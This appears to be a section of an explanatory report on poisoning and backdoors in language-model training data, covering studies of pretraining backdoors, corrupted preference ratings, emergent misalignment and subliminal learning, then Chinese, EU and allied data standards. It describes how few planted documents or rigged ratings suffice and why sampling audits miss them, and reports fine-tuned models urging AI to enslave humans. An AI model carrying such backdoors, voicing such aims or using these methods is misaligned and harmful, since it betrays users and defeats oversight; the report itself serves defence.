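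Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens that included planted documents. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker when it read a trigger. One trigger was a rare string that somebody would have to place where the agent would read it, and the other was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain.

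| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so 10.5% could mean a rate as low as 0.3% per attempt. Even that rate is serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

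These results took 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, so they don't show that 250 documents could have the same effect. The rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000. Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of these levels and attribute the lower rate with more documents to chance.

All three sizes of model were trained on the same number of planted documents, so here the larger ones were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues instead found that larger models kept less of a planted preference for one company over a rival after fine-tuning. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million kept less than 15%. The type of behaviour may explain the difference. Clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary answers, which can weaken a general preference. It rarely contains the trigger, so it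 is less likely to change how a model responds when the trigger appears.

Searching a corpus for the planted behaviour can also fail. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) reports that models learned a secret that appeared nowhere in their training text. The poisoned text that taught it made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models' scores on standard tests did not fall.

### Dishonest raters and users

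Attackers can also corrupt the feedback. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest rater using Anthropic's public comparisons on harmlessness. They reversed some labels so that the reward model would prefer harmful answers whenever a trigger was present. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) reduced the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, which is worse than guessing. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons held up even when 10% of the training comparisons were poisoned, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

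Getting the backdoor into the policy was much harder, because a dishonest rater can mislabel the answers used to train the reward model but not the new ones that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. It required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons for models of up to 13 billion parameters, or less when training ran longer or the attack concerned a single topic.

At one point, about 20 people had produced 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, an average of 4% each. If their share of the harmlessness data was similar, one dishonest rater could have corrupted the reward model, and two working together could have supplied the 5% needed to corrupt the policy as well.

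A chatbot's users have less control than hired raters, because they can only rate what the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single user could still plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits using only prompts and ratings. This took only hundreds of interactions with models of about 7 billion parameters.

The researchers' most striking figures come from an easier test, in which they put the poisoned examples directly into the training data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed. These results show that preference training can change what a model states as fact as well as its style, but they overstate what a user could achieve.

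A popular chatbot also receives far more feedback. Among 500,000 ratings, 200 malicious ones would make up 0.04% instead of 10%. Honest mistakes would matter less among so many ratings, but the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of coordinated bad examples might have as much effect as in a smaller set. Those experiments used demonstrations, so it remains unknown whether the same is true of ratings.

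### Narrow faults and broad misbehaviour

Data can cause similar damage without an attacker. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI. Yet when asked open questions on other subjects, the model sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original model gave none, and about 6% of the time on a broader set of questions chosen before the test.

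In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The insecure code was equally flawed with or without that request, so the flaws alone can't account for the result. One plausible explanation is that the model became more like a malicious or careless assistant in general, because such an assistant would write code with hidden flaws. A model trained to comply with harmful requests behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code, so the effect was more than a loss of refusals.

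The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only after a trigger. It also misbehaved on other subjects only after the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with other data, including bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. A dataset full of confident, wrong answers like the one about alcohol could therefore teach a model false medicine and also make it misaligned on other subjects.

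In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the damage as broad but uneven across test questions. A developer who tests only a handful of questions could therefore easily miss the problem or overestimate it. They also tried different learning schedules to find a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider harm, but found no strong example.

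### Traits hidden in unrelated data

An expert who read the training examples in emergent misalignment could at least find the security flaws, but in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used examples that seem to contain nothing to find. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

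Harmful traits can pass in the same way. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for control students. The trait also passed through worked solutions to mathematics problems, even after the researchers removed wrong and suspicious ones.

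The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the signal isn't a hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and a small training step moves the teacher's by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all, its parameters move by some Δ_S for which

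Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction, so the student can't move away from the teacher and will usually move towards it. The proof covers only small steps and doesn't predict which traits will pass to the student or how strongly.

Replications have been mixed. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also shown it in one Qwen and one Gemma model, but students only sometimes inherit the trait. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper focuses on open models, and outsiders can't easily check the explanation on the models where the effect is most reliable. Cloud and colleagues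 also saw a version of the effect in a small image classifier that did not use LoRA, which is evidence against LoRA being the whole cause.

The Gemma result comes from Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who also found that the effect was fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. For now, it seems sensible for developers to avoid training a model on text from a related model that misbehaves, however clean the text looks. This constrains the many developers who fine-tune models on outputs from earlier versions of the same model.

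### Recorded origin and limits on each source

A record of where each example came from would let a developer exclude such text without detecting anything in it. For downloaded files, the record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that an attacker can't reproduce with a different file. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now include hashes. But harmless changes to a file also change its hash. In one collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of them.

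For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each copy back while editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence helps against a page that was malicious from the start and never changed. But a developer who later discovers one planted document can use good records to find everything else from the same source.

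Developers can also limit how much any one source contributes. If no rater could supply more than 0.25% of the comparisons, poisoning 5% of them would take 20 dishonest raters instead of two. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, which would make it harder for a single rater to attach a bad label to a trigger. These limits work only if the developer can tell sources apart, but one person can open many accounts or websites.

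Rewriting the corpus with a language model is a partial defence. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed unnatural planted strings, such as those meant to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of planted false claims survived. The rewriting task does not require a model to remove a well-written sentence just because it is untrue.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

When a model misbehaves, its developer needs to find the training examples that caused the behavior. The simplest method is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, finds exact matches in trillions of tokens within seconds. It could trace a false claim about alcohol to the forum post it came from, but it could not trace a preference for owls that a model learned from number sequences, because those sequences don't mention owls.

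Influence functions estimate how an answer's probability would change if an example had counted slightly more in training:

influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ · g_example

Each g is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the log-probability of the answer or the example. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished model, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can change with little effect on the loss. A large positive result means learning the example made the answer more likely.

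*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied an approximation of this formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share an answer's ideas rather than its wording. But the estimated influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Calculating it for every document in a large corpus would also take enormous computation. The method is less useful when thousands of examples each contribute a little, as the insecure programs presumably did. Comparing whole groups of data may work better in such cases, as it did when OpenAI traced the goblins to one personality's reward.

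Knowing a dataset's effect before training on it would be better still. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice and sycophancy, and measured how much further a set of training answers lay along each direction than the model's own answers. This helped predict how fine-tuning would change the model, and it flagged some individual examples that a language-model filter had missed. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal response to a test question, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Both methods need a list of traits or questions to check, so they could still miss an unexpected trait.

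### Testing the finished model

Ordinary tests of ability reveal little about backdoors, since poisoned models can match clean ones on them. A targeted investigation can reveal more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports keeping training data available to testers, although the teams knew there was something to find.

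Removing a backdoor is harder when its trigger is unknown. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tests whether training a model to ignore one trigger also weakens others. The experiments cover eight backdoors and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They include a comparison with further training on clean text alone, which can itself weaken a backdoor.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Software can run the agent in an isolated environment, restrict it to approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures can stop a planted command even if nobody discovers the trigger.

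## Official standards for training data and labelling, 2023 to 2026

Developers usually choose their own methods for filtering training data, testing labellers and recording where documents came from, and outsiders can rarely check the results. The Chinese government has turned many of these practices into numerical requirements, so that an assessor can judge whether a company complies.

TC260, the committee responsible for China's national cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* in October 2023 and a finished technical document on the same subject in February 2024. The government then developed these documents into national standards, issued them in April 2025 and put them into force on 1 November 2025.

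The main Chinese standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654, which covers chatbots and similar services as a whole. The administration's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), GB/T 45652, adds detail on training data. Its *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), GB/T 45674, covers labelling.

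Formally, these standards are only recommended. But the service standard is meant to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so companies that need to register presumably have a strong reason to follow it. Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and other companies that provide such services helped to draft it.

### Thirty-one risks

The service standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's health, privacy, reputation or other rights. The last two, inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

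In these standards, *anquan* (safety or security) also covers political control. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese policy documents, concludes that the standards reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. A single pass rate for all these risks is therefore a poor measure of how well a company protects its users from bad medical advice.

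In a medical service, the list would settle the three raters' disagreement over the question about alcohol and medicine, because the confident, wrong answer would count as inaccurate and the flattering, evasive one as unhelpful. But inaccuracy and unhelpfulness aren't among the 29 risks that developers look for in training data. A forum post claiming that a few beers are fine would count as a risk only if the person checking it decided that it endangered health or was "false and harmful information".

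No item on the list specifically covers weapons or dangerous science, so a soberly written paper on how a virus spreads would be hard to place in any category. O'Brien and colleagues would have filtered out such a paper.

### How many documents to inspect

Before collecting data from a source, a company must inspect a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the 29 risks, the company must not use the source. It must sample again after collection and apply the same limit, which is useful because a website can change in the meantime. The service standard gives no reason for the 5% limit and doesn't specify how many documents the company must inspect from each source.

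Suppose exactly 5% of a source's documents are harmful. The chance that n documents drawn at random are all harmless is 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. A company that inspects 59 documents and finds nothing harmful can therefore be 95% confident that the source is below the limit. This is true whether the source has 100,000 documents or 100 million. If the sample does contain harmful documents, it has to be larger to give the same confidence:

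| Harmful documents found | Documents inspected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

If the company insists on this confidence with a small sample, it will reject many acceptable sources. A source with 2% harmful documents has only a 30% chance of producing a sample of 59 with no harmful documents. If the company instead compares the share of harmful documents in its sample with 5%, it will accept many bad sources. One harmful document in a sample of 20 is exactly 5%, which is allowed, so a source with 10% harmful documents would pass 39% of the time.

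The test of the finished corpus is much stronger. Companies must filter all their training data. In the assessment that follows, people manually check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Automatic tools, such as keyword searches or classifiers, also check at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that must pass. If 5% of the corpus were harmful, a sample of 4,000 items would contain about 200 harmful ones on average, and would have about a 1 in 500 chance of containing no more than the permitted 160.

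This calculation assumes that people recognise every harmful item. If they miss a third of them, a corpus with 5.5% harmful items will seem to have 3.7% and will usually pass. Reading more items wouldn't correct the estimate, because they would still miss the same kinds of harmful text.

The limit is also generous for a large corpus. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. If documents were equally long, 4% of that would be about 600 billion tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in filtering errors could leave a model with much of the knowledge they wanted to remove. So a 96% pass rate may show that a corpus is fairly free of pornography and abuse, but it is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

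### What counts as a source

The service standard allows a source to be a website's domain, a data provider or an open dataset, and this choice affects what the 5% limit excludes. A company that treats each website as a separate source has to reject a site full of harmful text. If it treats a large dataset as one source, it can accept the same site as long as the site makes up a small part of the dataset.

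A rule in the training-data standard seems to push companies to define a source as something larger than a single website. Data of one type, such as text in the same language, must come from at least two sources, and each must supply at least 1% of it, so there can be no more than 100 sources. If every website were a source, a company could train on Chinese text from at most 100 websites, which would rule out an ordinary web corpus.

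The rule is meant to ensure variety, but it sets a minimum for each source, and protecting against poisoning requires a maximum. A company could comply while taking 99% of its text from one supplier and 1% from another.

Companies that use foreign data must combine them with a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. "Foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The standard doesn't define a reasonable proportion.

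### Why a sample misses planted documents

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents. In a corpus of 260 million, that would be about one document in a million. A manual check of 4,000 documents would have a 0.4% chance of including one of the 250. For a 95% chance, people would have to read about 3.1 million documents, which would take roughly 52,000 hours at one a minute.

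The automatic check covers far more text. A tenth of the corpus would contain about 25 of the 250 planted documents, but the tools look only for the listed risks, and a document with a strange phrase followed by gibberish contains none of them. Even if the tools flagged all 25, the corpus would still pass, because the standard limits the share of bad documents and 25 is a negligible share of the 26 million checked, so the limit can't protect against an attack that needs only a small number of documents.

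Checking each website separately would improve the odds of seeing a planted document. If an attacker put all 250 on one site with 1,000 pages, a sample of 59 pages would contain about 15 of them. The inspectors might then notice something odd if they were looking for more than the listed risks.

The State Administration for Market Regulation addresses poisoning directly in its training-data standard. The standard recommends that companies look for large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data meant to weaken a model, and for examples with special features meant to cause particular errors. Because this is only a recommendation and the corresponding item in the assessment is optional, a company can comply without looking for poisoned data.

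The rules on recording origins are stricter. Companies must attach a web address to each item from the web, the names of the dataset and organisation to each item from an outside dataset, and a user identifier to each item from a user. Assessors check at least 1,000 items from each type of source. An earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), set the minimum at 100. These records are probably more useful than the 5% limit for security in the narrow sense, because they help developers trace planted documents to their source.

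### Rules for labellers and reviewers

Under the service standard, companies must train their labellers, give work only to those who pass a test, and retest them periodically. No one may review a task they labelled. Companies must also have separate written rules for labels used to train a model to perform tasks and labels used to train it to be safe.

For task labels, someone checks a sample from every batch. The company must relabel a batch that contains inaccurate content and discard one that contains illegal or otherwise prohibited content. For safety labels, at least one reviewer must approve each item.

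A reviewer should catch many careless mistakes, but not those that come from the written rules, which the labeller and reviewer both follow. The standard doesn't set a minimum rate of agreement between labellers. Assessors read the rules, training records and work logs, and check that different people did the labelling and the review. They don't have to relabel a sample, so their check shows that a review took place, but not that it was accurate.

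An earlier draft of the service standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), also required companies to give labellers adequate time for each task. The final version omits this requirement. The raters in SlashGear's account had complained of having too little time for their tasks.

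The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) proposed more detailed rules. It added an arbitrator to settle disagreements and a supervisor to do spot checks. It recommended that at least 30% of the labelled examples used for fine-tuning concern safety, and it would have required companies to discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels broke the rules. By December 2025, CSET had not found a public copy of the full final standard, so outsiders could not easily tell which of these numbers were in it.

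A 30% share would be a large change for some datasets, such as LIMA, where only 1.3% of the examples dealt with harmful requests. It could also be too high for some models, because too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. A fixed percentage is easy to check, but it encourages companies to add simple, repetitive examples to reach it.

The draft's own examples show how difficult it is to write good comparisons. One pair of answers is useful for training. A user asks how to run a red light safely, and the preferred answer explains why this is dangerous and illegal, while the rejected one advises avoiding cameras. In another pair, a user planning a trip asks about Beijing. The preferred answer is several paragraphs of praise, and the rejected one is two short sentences. A reward model trained on many pairs like this could easily learn to score longer and more flattering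 answers higher.

The documents may also conflict over harmful content in rejected answers. The annotation draft bans such content from demonstrations and preferred answers but allows it in rejected ones, so that a model can learn what to avoid. The final training-data standard requires filtered fine-tuning data to contain no known safety risks and makes no exception for rejected answers. Read literally, it would prevent a company from using the answer about cameras as a bad example.

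### Testing the answers

The service standard also sets tests for the finished model. Companies build their own question banks and update them at least once a month. The assessment draws questions from these banks at random.

| Questions | Minimum number tested | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| That the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused |
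| That the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The last row is sensible because without it a company could pass by training a model to refuse almost everything, as Anthropic's early models tended to do with sensitive requests. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a general-purpose chatbot can't comply by refusing to discuss these subjects. Its answers must also avoid the political content on the list.

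The safety test uses the model's output before any further processing, so even good filtering can't mask an unsafe model. Users of a filtered service may see fewer harmful answers than the test result suggests.

The overall pass rate can still hide a serious weakness. The full set must have at least 2,000 questions, but only 20 of them have to concern danger to somebody's health. If a company includes no more than that, a random selection of 1,000 will contain about 10 such questions. A model that gives dangerous advice on all 10 can still score 99% and pass. Requiring a minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but reliable scores would need more questions per risk.

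Companies might also train models on the questions used to test them. The standard suggests making a model safer by optimising it with a collection of risky questions and then testing it again. This is reasonable if the final assessment uses new questions, but if it reuses the same ones, a high score may show only that the model has learned those answers.

The final standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which the 2024 draft did not require. Assessors check that the company has a method and has kept records of using it. They don't test the method on a model with a known backdoor, so a company could meet this requirement with a method that can't detect backdoors.

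### Whether companies will comply

CSET writes in its introduction to the translated service standard that it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. CSET also criticises delays in publishing the standards. The government issued the service standard in April 2025 but did not put the text online until the end of June.

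Some rules are easy for an outsider to test. For example, if users turn off training on their messages through a menu, doing so must take no more than four clicks from the main screen. But an outsider can't check how many documents a company sampled from a website or whether a reviewer read each safety label. The service standard allows outside bodies to use its tests, but many of the checks depend on records the company produced.

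China also wants to expand the labelling industry. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Labeling Industry* (2025), issued by the National Development and Reform Commission and three other government bodies, sets out a policy for this but does not name labelling techniques to support.

### Legal duties and security advice elsewhere

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also check the data for bias. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

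Article 10 has no equivalent of the 5% limit, which makes compliance harder to measure, but it ties data quality to the system's purpose. A dataset with few errors could still fail if it left out patients with liver disease and the system was meant to advise them. That omission would not affect the result of the Chinese sampling test, because inspectors count harmful items among the documents present.

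The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The 2024 draft of China's service standard recommended a narrower summary, about intellectual property in the training data, but the final version dropped that recommendation. Outsiders can use a public summary to ask about sources that a company might otherwise not mention, but they can't learn from it how accurate the labels were or whether anyone tampered with the data.

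In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security that focuses mainly on tampering. The agencies advise developers to track where data came from and to use cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes. These measures can't help if a file already contained planted documents when its publisher signed it.
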